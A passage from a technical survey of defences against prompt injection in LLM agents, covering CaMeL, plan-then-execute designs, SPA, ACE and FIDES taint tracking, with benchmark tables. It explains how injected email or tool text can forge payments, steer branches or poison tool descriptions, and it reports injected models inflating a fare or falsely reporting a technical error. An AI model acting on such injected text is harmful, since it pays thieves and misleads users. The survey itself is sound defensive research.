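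A sensible policy for send_payment would require a trusted recipient. The interpreter would then stop payment of the forged Acme bill, because the account number comes from an email. Like strict integrity, this policy would also stop payment of the real bill, whose account number comes from an email too. Willison describes a similar case with an email address: the system sends the message if the user's policies already list the address as trusted, and otherwise asks the user to approve it. Similarly, Acme would be paid without a prompt only if its account were already on a list of approved payees. The system therefore brings back the approval prompts that Willison hoped to avoid in 2023, but only for calls that the policies cannot settle.

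Even without policies, CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define this as confining the agent to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of an existing plan runs, which is called branch steering, but it cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain. The guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. Later work also found that the interpreter fails to record some dependencies between values.

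Dividing the work this way can also help privacy. Writing the program requires a capable model, but a smaller model on the user's own machine could handle easier tasks, such as extracting an account number from an email. The company hosting the planning model would then see the user's request but not the user's emails.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, arguing that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it difficult to analyse a plan before running it. It recommends a small purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. CaMeL's subset of Python does leave out some features that make analysis difficult, including arbitrary `while` loops. Nikolaou and colleagues translated CaMeL programs into finite-state models and checked 22 of the 28 policies written for AgentDojo before any tool ran. Most of the other six depended on facts available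 only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file.

### The original result and later measurements

Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's original AgentDojo result as 77% of tasks solved with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within the system's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report the same ratios for the median task with GPT-4o, and found that no other defence they compared used more tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an agent without it.

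Later tests support the security result but not the finding that little utility is lost. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the original code and policies on three of AgentDojo's four suites, omitting workspace. In their adaptive attack, a separate model rewrites each injection over six rounds, guided by how often earlier versions succeeded.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Adaptive attack success, no defence | Adaptive attack success, CaMeL |
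|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and rewriting the injections barely helped the attacker. This is to be expected, since better wording cannot defeat an interpreter that does not rely on recognising hostile text. The few successful attacks were all in the travel suite. But CaMeL reduced utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the original seven-point loss.

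Part of the difference comes from the choice of models and tasks. Most of these models are small, and writing a correct program without seeing any data is harder than taking one step at a time. CaMeL also seems to do better on the workspace suite. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all four suites with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 28 of the 40 workspace tasks but only 21 of the 57 in the other suites. Ma and colleagues' result for the same model on those 57 tasks works out to 23 completed, which is close to Nikolaou and colleagues' 21.

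The run by Nikolaou and colleagues also helps explain why CaMeL did not complete the other tasks. They compared CaMeL with their own extension, which checks plans in advance. In 22 tasks, both systems let the program run, but it did not do what the user wanted. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for violating a policy, although there was no attack. Six of those 17 were among the 16 banking tasks. Nine more tasks passed only under the extension, mostly because CaMeL blocked them over facts such as who could read a file. If a person had been present to approve calls, some of the blocked tasks would presumably have gone through, but with more interruptions.

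Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of the fixed program separately by running CaMeL with no policies. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Putting each agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models therefore appear to reduce the loss considerably, but with only two strong models and 112 tasks, it is difficult to say how far this will go.

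### A policy for every tool

CaMeL's protection against a false account number depends entirely on policies that someone has to write. AgentDojo's simulated tools needed 28 policies for actions with side effects. The outputs of 46 read-only functions also needed rules for which parts to trust and who may read them. A company that connects its agent to a new payroll system would have to write such rules for every function in it and revise them whenever the system changed. Willison writes that he is deeply nervous about anything that requires end users to think about security policies, having struggled for years with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service.

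Researchers have run into this problem as well. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on a second benchmark because that would have required extensive new policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison for a similar reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies because their results would otherwise have depended on an arbitrary choice of policies from many possible ones. Their attack figures therefore only cover CaMeL without policies, which stops the added payment but would still pay a forged invoice, as the 2023 design would.

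For some tools, nobody can write a useful policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can restrict the recipients of send_email(to, subject, body) because the call always means the same thing, but the meaning of click(x, y) depends on what is at that point on the screen. The same click could log the user in or delete a file, and knowing where the coordinates came from does little to help predict which.

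Each policy also checks only a single call, when the program makes it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket its agent opens to be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. A check on individual calls can't express this requirement naturally, because the violation is an omission. In another of their examples, an agent needs approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, after the earlier steps have run.

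Even a complete set of policies covers only what the agent does with its tools. If a hostile document leads the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, CaMeL will display it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from its aims.

### Planning without seeing

The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. An ordinary agent can call a tool and see from the result that the figure it needs is in a field called `total_due`, but CaMeL's planner must know the field's name in advance. The standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench do not give the structure of what each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it to all of them, as was done in the original evaluation of CaMeL. They consider this a modest task that developers need to do only once for each set of tools. It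 is probably harder for tools run by outside companies, because their output can change without notice. Emails and web pages have no fixed structure to document, so the program passes them to the quarantined model.

Even when the format is known, the planner has to write the program without seeing the data's contents. The invoice program above assumes that the email contains the account number. If the email instead says that the bill is on Acme's customer website, an ordinary agent can look there, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes a branch for that case. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failed tasks in their tests failed because the system committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an executor could not find records for the requested dates or machine and returned similar ones, which the rest of the program treated as correct.

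AgentDojo barely tests for this weakness, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan along the way, according to a count in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues built 60 new tasks that all require it. For example, a shopping website might turn out to require a login and then email a one-time code that the agent has to fetch. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's fixed program for the failures. Missing policies may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues thought CaMeL would need extensive new ones for this benchmark.

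A planner that never sees the screen can partly compensate by anticipating more. Foerster and colleagues instructed their planner to write out what to do in each situation it might meet, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open, and to have a quarantined model check the screen before every action. The resulting programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

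The planner can anticipate actions only if the user's request gives it some idea of which ones might be needed, as it doesn't when the user asks the agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues' FIDES system relaxes the design by calling the planner again after each step while still hiding untrusted results from it. But as Foerster and colleagues point out, both systems have trouble when the untrusted data specifies what to do next.

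## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

CaMeL's generated program is one form of a design called plan-then-execute. The planner writes its plan before any component reads untrusted content, and that content cannot change the plan afterwards. The design also has advantages unrelated to security. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, note that an expensive model can plan once and cheaper models or ordinary code can carry out the steps, and that a plan written in advance gives auditors something to inspect.

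For the Acme invoice, the plan might be to read the email, have a quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and make one payment. As in the dual-LLM design, an attacker can't add a payment but can still forge the bill, because the plan fixes which calls to make and the email supplies their arguments. Del Rosario and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the website can't add a step to this plan, but can put a phishing message in the email that the plan already sends.

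The protection also depends on how much freedom the executor has within a step. In the systems Del Rosario and colleagues describe, the executor may be a simple loop that calls one function per step or a complete agent that chooses its own tools. Even with a fixed plan, an agent that carries out the single step "find the Acme invoice and pay it" has the same weakness as the accounts assistant described earlier. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools the current step needs, so that it cannot send email while adding up a bill. This helps only if the planner puts reading and paying in separate steps.

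### Plans that the agent can depart from

Some systems write a plan but do not enforce it. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, examines one such system, IsolateGPT, which runs each third-party app in isolation. Its planner writes a detailed plan, but the system keeps only the list of apps. A second model then reads each app's output and decides what to do next. Li and colleagues gave IsolateGPT two taxi-fare apps, one malicious. When the malicious app returned a warning that all the fare apps were being used for crime, the model stopped before calling the honest one and reported a technical error to the user. In another attack, the malicious app's output made the model inflate the honest app's fare when reporting it.

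A list of permitted tools also fails if the attacker needs only tools on the list. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) asked SecGPT, the public implementation of IsolateGPT, to read emails about budgets and notify a manager of any large budget. The task required a tool for sending email, so when an injected message led the model to send the budgets to an attacker, the system treated the request as legitimate.

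*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the agent choose its own tool calls but checks each one against a plan. An isolated planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, lists the calls the task should need. A call that matches the list exactly goes ahead, and a call to an unlisted tool is blocked. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, as with "lastweek" for "last_week".

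The system was tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks planted in tool results, using an agent instructed to obey any command it found there. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. Without the judge, the system raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The judge reduced the overall false alarm rate to 1.5%.

The zero is weak evidence of how well the judge works, because InjecAgent's attacks call tools that the user's task does not need, and the simple rule already blocks those. A forged account number would reach the judge, but the judge also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the agent writes after reading the hostile text. The list does not fix the order or number of calls either, so a second payment identical to the first would also match it. An interpreter that runs only the steps in the plan would not run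 extra or reordered calls.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Enforcing a plan is useful only if the planner can write a good one in advance. Costa and colleagues define when this is possible. They describe a task as t = (q, T, D), where q is the user's request, T is the list of tools and D is the set of states that the user's data might be in at the start. For each state d, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task. Leaving out queries to the model, which do not affect the outcome, a task is data-independent if

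⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply to the user, works whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent.

Forwarding the top three emails in a mailbox to a colleague on Slack is data-independent. The agent calls `read_emails(number=3)` and then `send_message`, with a reference to the first call's result as the message. Costa and colleagues' examples treat such a reference as the same argument whatever it points to. Creating a calendar event if any of the three emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because whether the agent should call `set_event` depends on the emails' contents.

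A fixed plan can still handle the meeting request if the plan language allows conditions, because the planner can write a branch for each outcome in advance, though this leaves the plan open to branch steering. "Do the tasks in this email" is harder because the email could ask for anything, so no list of branches covers it. The planner could write a step that means "do whatever the email asks", but the executor would then be choosing actions after reading untrusted text, as in an ordinary agent.

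Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Suite | Data-independent, tools only | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

Twenty of the tasks, about a fifth, are data-dependent, but *AgentDyn* counted only six that require an agent to revise its plan. This suggests that branches written in advance could cover most of the 20, though the comparison is rough because the two counts used different criteria.

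A data-independent task can still be unsafe. If Acme's email always contains an account number, an agent can plan to pay the invoice before reading the email, but the same plan would also pay a thief who imitates Acme.

### Planning from trusted results

Wu and colleagues' f-secure system plans one step at a time, without requiring a complete plan at the start, but its planner may see only trusted results. The planner is a language model, a rule-based executor carries out each step, and a security monitor controls what returns to the planner.

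Each step is a structured record that names the tool or model to run, its inputs and the expected output. As in the dual-LLM design, an input can be a reference to a result that the planner has not received. If the planner requests a result before choosing its next step, the monitor checks each item's label and withholds any item marked U. In the budget example, the search returned one email from the attacker and two from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024. The planner received only the colleagues' emails and correctly notified the manager about the larger budget.

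Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the sequence of steps, π, that the system generates for a request q. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are two versions of all the information the system can reach, identical in everything trusted but possibly different in everything else. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

The guarantee is about probabilities because a language model may produce different steps on different runs. An attacker who rewrites every untrusted email and web page cannot make any sequence of steps more or less likely. Legitimate outsiders cannot influence the steps either. If the only budget over the limit had come from an outside contractor, the planner would not have read it and the manager would have received no warning.

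No InjecAgent attack succeeded against f-secure with any of the four models tested, while attacks on ordinary agents succeeded up to 67.4% of the time. This result follows almost directly from the setup, because Wu and colleagues labelled every tool output in the test as untrusted (U), so the planner read none of them. In usefulness tests, f-secure matched or beat an ordinary agent in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the tasks were typing out words with letter tools and answering questions from a small database, which gave the monitor little to hide from the planner.

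Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure does not check the integrity of every tool call's arguments, so it could still pay a forged bill. Wu and colleagues accept that an attacker may influence the data being processed and rely on the fixed steps to limit the harm.

Failed steps give attackers another, smaller opening. When a step fails, the monitor requests a new one from the planner. An outsider could therefore affect what the planner does next by sending a malformed file that causes a failure, even if the planner never reads the file. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability, presumably including this one. The attacker can do little more than trigger a retry, but would have much more influence over the planner if the system told it why the step had failed.

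### Hostile tool descriptions

A planner normally reads descriptions of the available tools, and f-secure treats these descriptions as trusted. If one of the tools is a malicious third-party app, its developer can influence the plan before the agent has opened any email. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on IsolateGPT with two fare apps. They added an instruction to one app's description to leave out the other. The planner omitted it, and the user saw only the malicious app's fare.

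The ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) system hides the installed apps from the planner. If a user asks it to email a file to John, a model first generates the "abstract apps" that the request seems to need, such as a file reader and an email sender. Each has a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs, but no code. The planner then writes a program in restricted Python that calls these abstract apps.

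ACE looks at the user's installed apps only after this step. It discards apps whose descriptions are unlike those of the abstract apps. A model then judges each remaining pair separately, deciding whether the installed app can do the abstract app's job, so one app's description cannot lead the model to reject another app. The model also writes code to translate between the abstract and installed apps' formats. A static check rejects combinations that would send data to an app without clearance for it, such as bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. Finally, the program runs with each app in its own container.

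When Li and colleagues repeated the fare attacks, the malicious app returned text where the program expected a number. The program recorded a type error for that app and still displayed the honest app's fare. A false fare in the correct format would have passed the type check, as a false account number does.

A malicious app can also get into the plan if its description fits the request. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, ACE ran an attacker's app three times, each time because it suited the request. Li and colleagues do not count these as security violations. That is reasonable for measuring whether injected instructions worked, but it would not reassure a user whose financial data went to the app.

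The matching stage also reduces utility. On InjecAgent, ACE blocked every attack but ran the expected app in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. Requests become more expensive as the number of pairs to compare grows. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about one cent with one tool installed and 27 cents with 26. Li and colleagues say they cannot formally guarantee that the privacy check is sound, because Python's runtime behaviour is too complex.

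### Checking a complete plan before it runs

SPA, the system whose utility losses came up in the discussion of Biba, combines a complete plan with the check on arguments that f-secure lacks. Girrens and Wang divide its handling of each request into six procedures:

1. SPA assembles what the planner may see, which includes earlier requests and descriptions of stored results, but not the results themselves.
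2. The planner writes the whole plan in a single model call.
3. If the planner used abstract tools, as in ACE, SPA matches them to installed ones. This mode is optional.
4. A validator checks that the plan is well formed, for example that no step uses a value before another step has produced it.
5. A verifier works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with what each tool may receive.
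6. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written, and SPA stores the results with their labels.

A failure at any point ends the request, and the planner cannot try again. Girrens and Wang designed it this way because, if the verifier returned its objections, the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

The plan language allows only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying something to the user, branching and looping. It does not allow arithmetic or free code inside a tool's arguments, so the verifier can tell from the plan alone which values reach which calls. On the two-level scale, the label of a step that uses the values x₁, …, xₙ is

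λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where pc is the label of the conditions under which the step runs. The pc term matters when a payment's recipient and amount both come from the user but an email determines whether the payment happens. The arguments are T, the condition is U, and the verifier therefore refuses the payment. It is more lenient about what the user sees. If a plan would display something that the policy forbids, SPA blanks out that item and shows the rest.

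### An invoice stored on Monday and paid on Tuesday

Fixing the plan for one task does not protect later tasks if the agent remembers what it read. Girrens and Wang give an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch the Acme invoice and keep its details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, an instruction hidden in it could change Tuesday's plan, but if the planner cannot see anything from Monday, it has no record of the invoice it is supposed to pay.

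SPA stores each result as an artifact with three parts: the value, its security label and a description for later planners. The description records the result's format, what it represents, why the earlier plan needed it and which request produced it. Monday's planner wrote the explanatory parts of the description before any tool ran, so the invoice's author could not influence them. On Tuesday, the planner can recognise the artifact from its description and write a step to retrieve it. The interpreter retrieves the value only when it runs that step, after the verifier has given the value its label from Monday. The account number is still labelled U, so SPA rejects the plan to pay that account.

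To test this, Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, which presents each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as a conversation of two to five requests. For each task, they drew a graph by hand showing which results later actions depend on, and a program split the task where one part passes a result to the next. GPT-5.4 then wrote a natural request for each part, and the researchers reviewed the wording. In one task, the user asks about a networking event, then asks for the invitees' email addresses in a separate message. The injection enters at the start, the agent keeps its memory throughout, and the benchmark scores the result after the last request.

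Hiding the stored values did not stop the planner from finding them. When an earlier request had stored a suitable artifact, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without information-flow checks and 89.9% with them. The security and utility results, all with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Information-flow checks | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
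|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

The fixed plan accounts for most of the measured security. With the checks off, only four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all during the same banking task. Three caused unauthorised transfers and one changed a password. The checks stopped these four attacks but lowered utility by 24 points. These results may understate the value of the checks, because AgentDojo has few tests involving false account numbers, the problem that the checks address best.

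The remaining 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDojo-MQ is about two runs. Girrens and Wang report two travel runs that the benchmark scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan, so the true rate may well be zero. They also warn that the injections were not designed to stay in memory and take effect later. Even when they let later planners read the stored values, the attack success rate was only 0.6%, which suggests that the test is too easy.

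### Why SPA refuses legitimate tasks

With the checks on, the verifier stopped 53% of AgentDojo runs and about 37% reached execution, compared with about 81% with the checks off. The rejected plans typically passed an untrusted tool's output to a tool that requires trusted input, as a plan to pay Acme using details from its email would.

Some of the refusals happen because the labels are coarse. Girrens and Wang give each variable one label, so a single untrusted field can taint a whole record. Each tool also has one integrity requirement for all its inputs, so a payment tool that needs a trusted recipient also needs a trusted amount and reference note. Labeling each field separately and setting a requirement for each argument would allow some of the refused plans.

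Finer labels would not help with Acme's account number, because it does come from an untrusted email. SPA has no endorsement mechanism, so neither a supplier registry nor the user's approval can raise the number's label to T. The planner also cannot try an alternative after the verifier refuses, such as fetching the number from the registry, because it receives no notice of the refusal.

The checks lower utility by 25 points in the workspace suite, 28.6 in Slack and 35 in travel, but only 6.25 in banking. The banking figure is probably misleading. Girrens and Wang found that five of the 16 banking tasks pass AgentDojo's test even if nothing has run, so a system that refused every banking request would appear to complete 31% of them.

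SPA's optional abstract mode did much worse than ACE's own results suggest. Its utility on AgentDojo was 14.1% with the checks off and 6.7% with them on. Both figures are low because about three quarters of runs failed when SPA tried to match the invented tools to real ones. AgentDojo's tools and the small model probably made this matching harder.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Replanning is the main practical difficulty with all of these designs. Letting the planner read unexpected results might allow it to complete some of the tasks that CaMeL failed, but if a result contains an attacker's text, the attacker regains the influence over control flow that the fixed plan removed. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a fixed plan for security and a replanning loop for recovering from errors, but an agent cannot fully have both if the errors contain untrusted text.

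Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents need to replan anyway. In one of their examples, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales. The agent calls the company's billing service and gets an error because the service has moved to a new address. A useful agent would consult the new documentation and change its call, while an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. In another example, a programmer asks an agent to run the tests and fix whatever fails. Each repair depends on the last failure and may cause a new one, so nobody could write out all the branches beforehand.

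Permissions may have to change along with the plan. An agent investigating a crash might discover that the evidence is in a production log its original policy did not let it read. It could learn which other files it needs only by reading that log.

These examples differ in how much they conflict with Biba's rules. If the billing service and its documentation are trusted sources, f-secure could show the error to its planner and let it choose another call without breaking its guarantee. The test failures are harder to handle, because a failure log can contain text from code that outsiders contributed. SPA would stop in both cases, since it never replans, even from trusted results. A designer could recover some flexibility by letting the planner see trusted errors.

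For the rest, Xiang and colleagues want a language model to help decide which changes are legitimate, with strict limits on its input and on what it can decide. Under one proposal, this judge would receive only a structured description of the change, such as the old address and its replacement, and not the page that prompted it. This leaves an attacker little room to manipulate the judge. But the description alone doesn't establish whether the new address is genuine, since false documentation would lead to a change that looks much the same. The judge would also need a trusted reference, such as a list of the company's own addresses.

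Another proposal is to have a model write a small checking program for each result. If the agent needs Acme's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from a particular cell of a particular table and ignore the prose on the page. This would keep out injected instructions, but not a false number in that cell.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest training a model to repeat any instruction it is about to follow, so that ordinary software can trace the wording to its source. The system could then block instructions from untrusted sources or ask the user about them. The method depends on the model reporting its instructions faithfully, because the software can't trace an instruction that the model follows without repeating. Xiang and colleagues offer this faithful reporting as a hypothesis.

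Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that using a model in this way rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones take a lot of effort, while keeping the agent useful. That may be a sensible trade for an agent that edits code in a disposable copy of a project. It is harder to accept for one that can empty a bank account, because a single successful attack could be worth that effort.

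People would decide ambiguous cases. For example, a bug report might ask the agent to download and run a script to reproduce the fault, and that request could be routine or an attack. Similarly, an agent asked to do the tasks in an email could read it, propose a plan and wait for approval. The user would then have to judge a plan that the email's author had influenced.

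## Taint tracking of contexts and tool arguments

SPA can check labels before anything runs because the whole plan already exists. An agent that chooses each call after seeing the last result has no complete plan to check, so a monitor must work out the labels while the agent runs. It uses taint tracking, which means carrying labels from inputs to everything computed from them and checking the labels before an action.

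### Why exact tracking fails inside a model

In an ordinary program, each operation has explicit inputs, so a taint tracker can follow data through individual operations. Suppose a program reads a surname from a web form into `name`, then computes `greeting = "Dear " + name` and `total = 2 * price`. The tracker marks `name` as tainted because it came from outside. It also marks `greeting`, because `name` went into it, but leaves `total` unmarked. If the program puts `greeting` into a database command, the tracker can block the command.

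Any token in a language model's context may influence any token of its output, and comparing the input and output texts does not reveal which tokens did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) points out that a model may paraphrase or translate an attacker's text until none of the wording survives. The text may also determine which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call.

The safe rule is to assume that everything in the context influenced the output. If the context contains messages m₁, …, mₙ, then

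ℓ(output) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ).

This has the same effect as Biba's low-water mark.

### The labelled loop in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, starts from this rule and adds a way to keep the planner's context trusted. Its loop works as follows:

1. The system message and the user's request enter the conversation with the label T.
2. The planner queries the model. The model's output gets the join of the labels of the conversation and the tool descriptions.
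3. If the output is a tool call, the policy engine checks the label of the call and the labels of its arguments, and refuses the call if they break the policy.
4. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any data the tool may have written gets the same label.

The fourth step stops data from losing its label in storage. If the agent saves part of an untrusted email to a file, the text is still labeled U when the agent reads the file back.

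A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation, so one untrusted email lowers the whole conversation to U. FIDES checks each field of a result separately. If adding a field would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can therefore see an email's trusted timestamp while the body stays hidden. Willison's dual-LLM design hides every tool result from the planner, whereas the FIDES planner can use trusted results directly when choosing its next step.

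The planner can pass a hidden variable to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also open the variable, which lowers the conversation's label. (FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a narrow type, such as yes or no, which is a form of endorsement.)

When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program fills in the stored value and keeps its label. A trusted call can therefore have untrusted arguments, and the policy can treat each argument differently. For `send_message(recipient, message)`, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but allowing an untrusted message.

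For the Acme invoice, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to pay Acme | Context T | Context T |
| `read_email` returns the message | Context U | Context T, hidden body U |
| A model extracts the account number and amount | Context U | Context T, both hidden values U |
| Planner requests `send_payment` | Call U, arguments U | Call T, arguments U |
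| Outcome if only the call must be T | Refused | Allowed |
| Outcome if the call and recipient must be T | Refused | Refused |

Both policies stop an instruction in the email from adding a second payment, as long as the planner does not open the hidden text. As with CaMeL, only a policy that requires a trusted recipient also blocks payment of a forged invoice, but it blocks payment of the genuine invoice too.

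### What the AgentDojo tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. AgentDojo does not include labels, so they labeled a data field untrusted (U) if any of the benchmark's injection tasks targeted it. If one attack used the body of an email, they labeled all email bodies U. They therefore chose the labels knowing the attacks, which nobody could do in advance for a real mailbox.

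With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner sometimes opened a hidden variable and followed the instructions in it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner, so the security came from the policies. Hiding results let the agent complete more tasks under those policies.

The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the basic planner and three against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues found that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks some calls that the policy blocked and some harmless actions that it allowed. They also excluded attacks that only changed the text shown to the user, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES does not try to prevent these attacks.

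For payments, the tested policy checked only the call's label, not its arguments. It would have allowed payment of a forged Acme invoice, and AgentDojo rarely tests this kind of attack.

Averaging each planner's results over the four suites gives the following task completion rates without attacks:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
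| Basic, with policy checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Costa and colleagues report that the added machinery lowered task completion by 6.3 points for o1 with the checks off. The drop was 23.7 points for GPT-4o, because it often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it needed to. The full effect of security is larger. With its checks on, FIDES completed about 34 points fewer tasks than an undefended basic planner with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better.

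The travel suite was an exception. With GPT-4o, the basic planner completed 73% of the travel tasks under the policies, while FIDES completed 41%. Many of these tasks needed only tools that could run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing, so hiding results made the tasks harder without allowing more tool calls. With o1, the gap was smaller, with the basic planner at 75% and FIDES at 68%.

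Many of the remaining failures were refusals that the policy intended, such as banking tasks that told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. In one case, the agent perhaps should not have succeeded. The user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden, so the planner judged from the large amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because it labeled transaction amounts T. It did so only because no attack in the benchmark used them, although anyone who sends a transfer can choose its amount.

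### Over-tainting

Over-tainting, also called label creep, is the same problem the low-water mark has. Labels can only become more restrictive, so an agent can do less and less as it works. Asking the user to approve every blocked call restores the lost function, but it brings back the careless clicking that Willison expected.

Splitting work among several agents helps because an agent that has not received the untrusted data keeps its label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much splitting can help in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated random tasks of up to 20 dependent tool calls, divided the calls among agents and measured the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. Their labels represented sensitive data, but the join works the same way for untrusted data. An agent took on the label of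 anything it received or passed along, and nothing could remove a label.

The star network in the simulation, which corresponds to the usual arrangement of a planner with executors around it, did poorly. When four of the 20 calls introduced the restrictive label, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher in the star than in an ideal network for the task, compared with about four points higher in a hierarchy and about three in a ring. In a star, messages between executors pass through the hub, which then carries the label into its later exchanges. A network in which every agent could contact every other did as well as the ideal one, but it has many more channels to monitor, with 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20.

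Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, but Gregory and colleagues found that even the ideal network could not reliably prevent it. The simulation used no language models, and it may overstate the loss for planners like the one in FIDES, which can pass on a hidden value without reading it. Still, rearranging the agents does not help when an agent has to read untrusted text and then take a privileged action.

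### Leaving irrelevant text out of the context

Many payments do not depend on everything the agent has read. If the agent reads a newsletter and then pays the rent, the newsletter probably did not influence the payment. A system that could establish this could label the payment request T.

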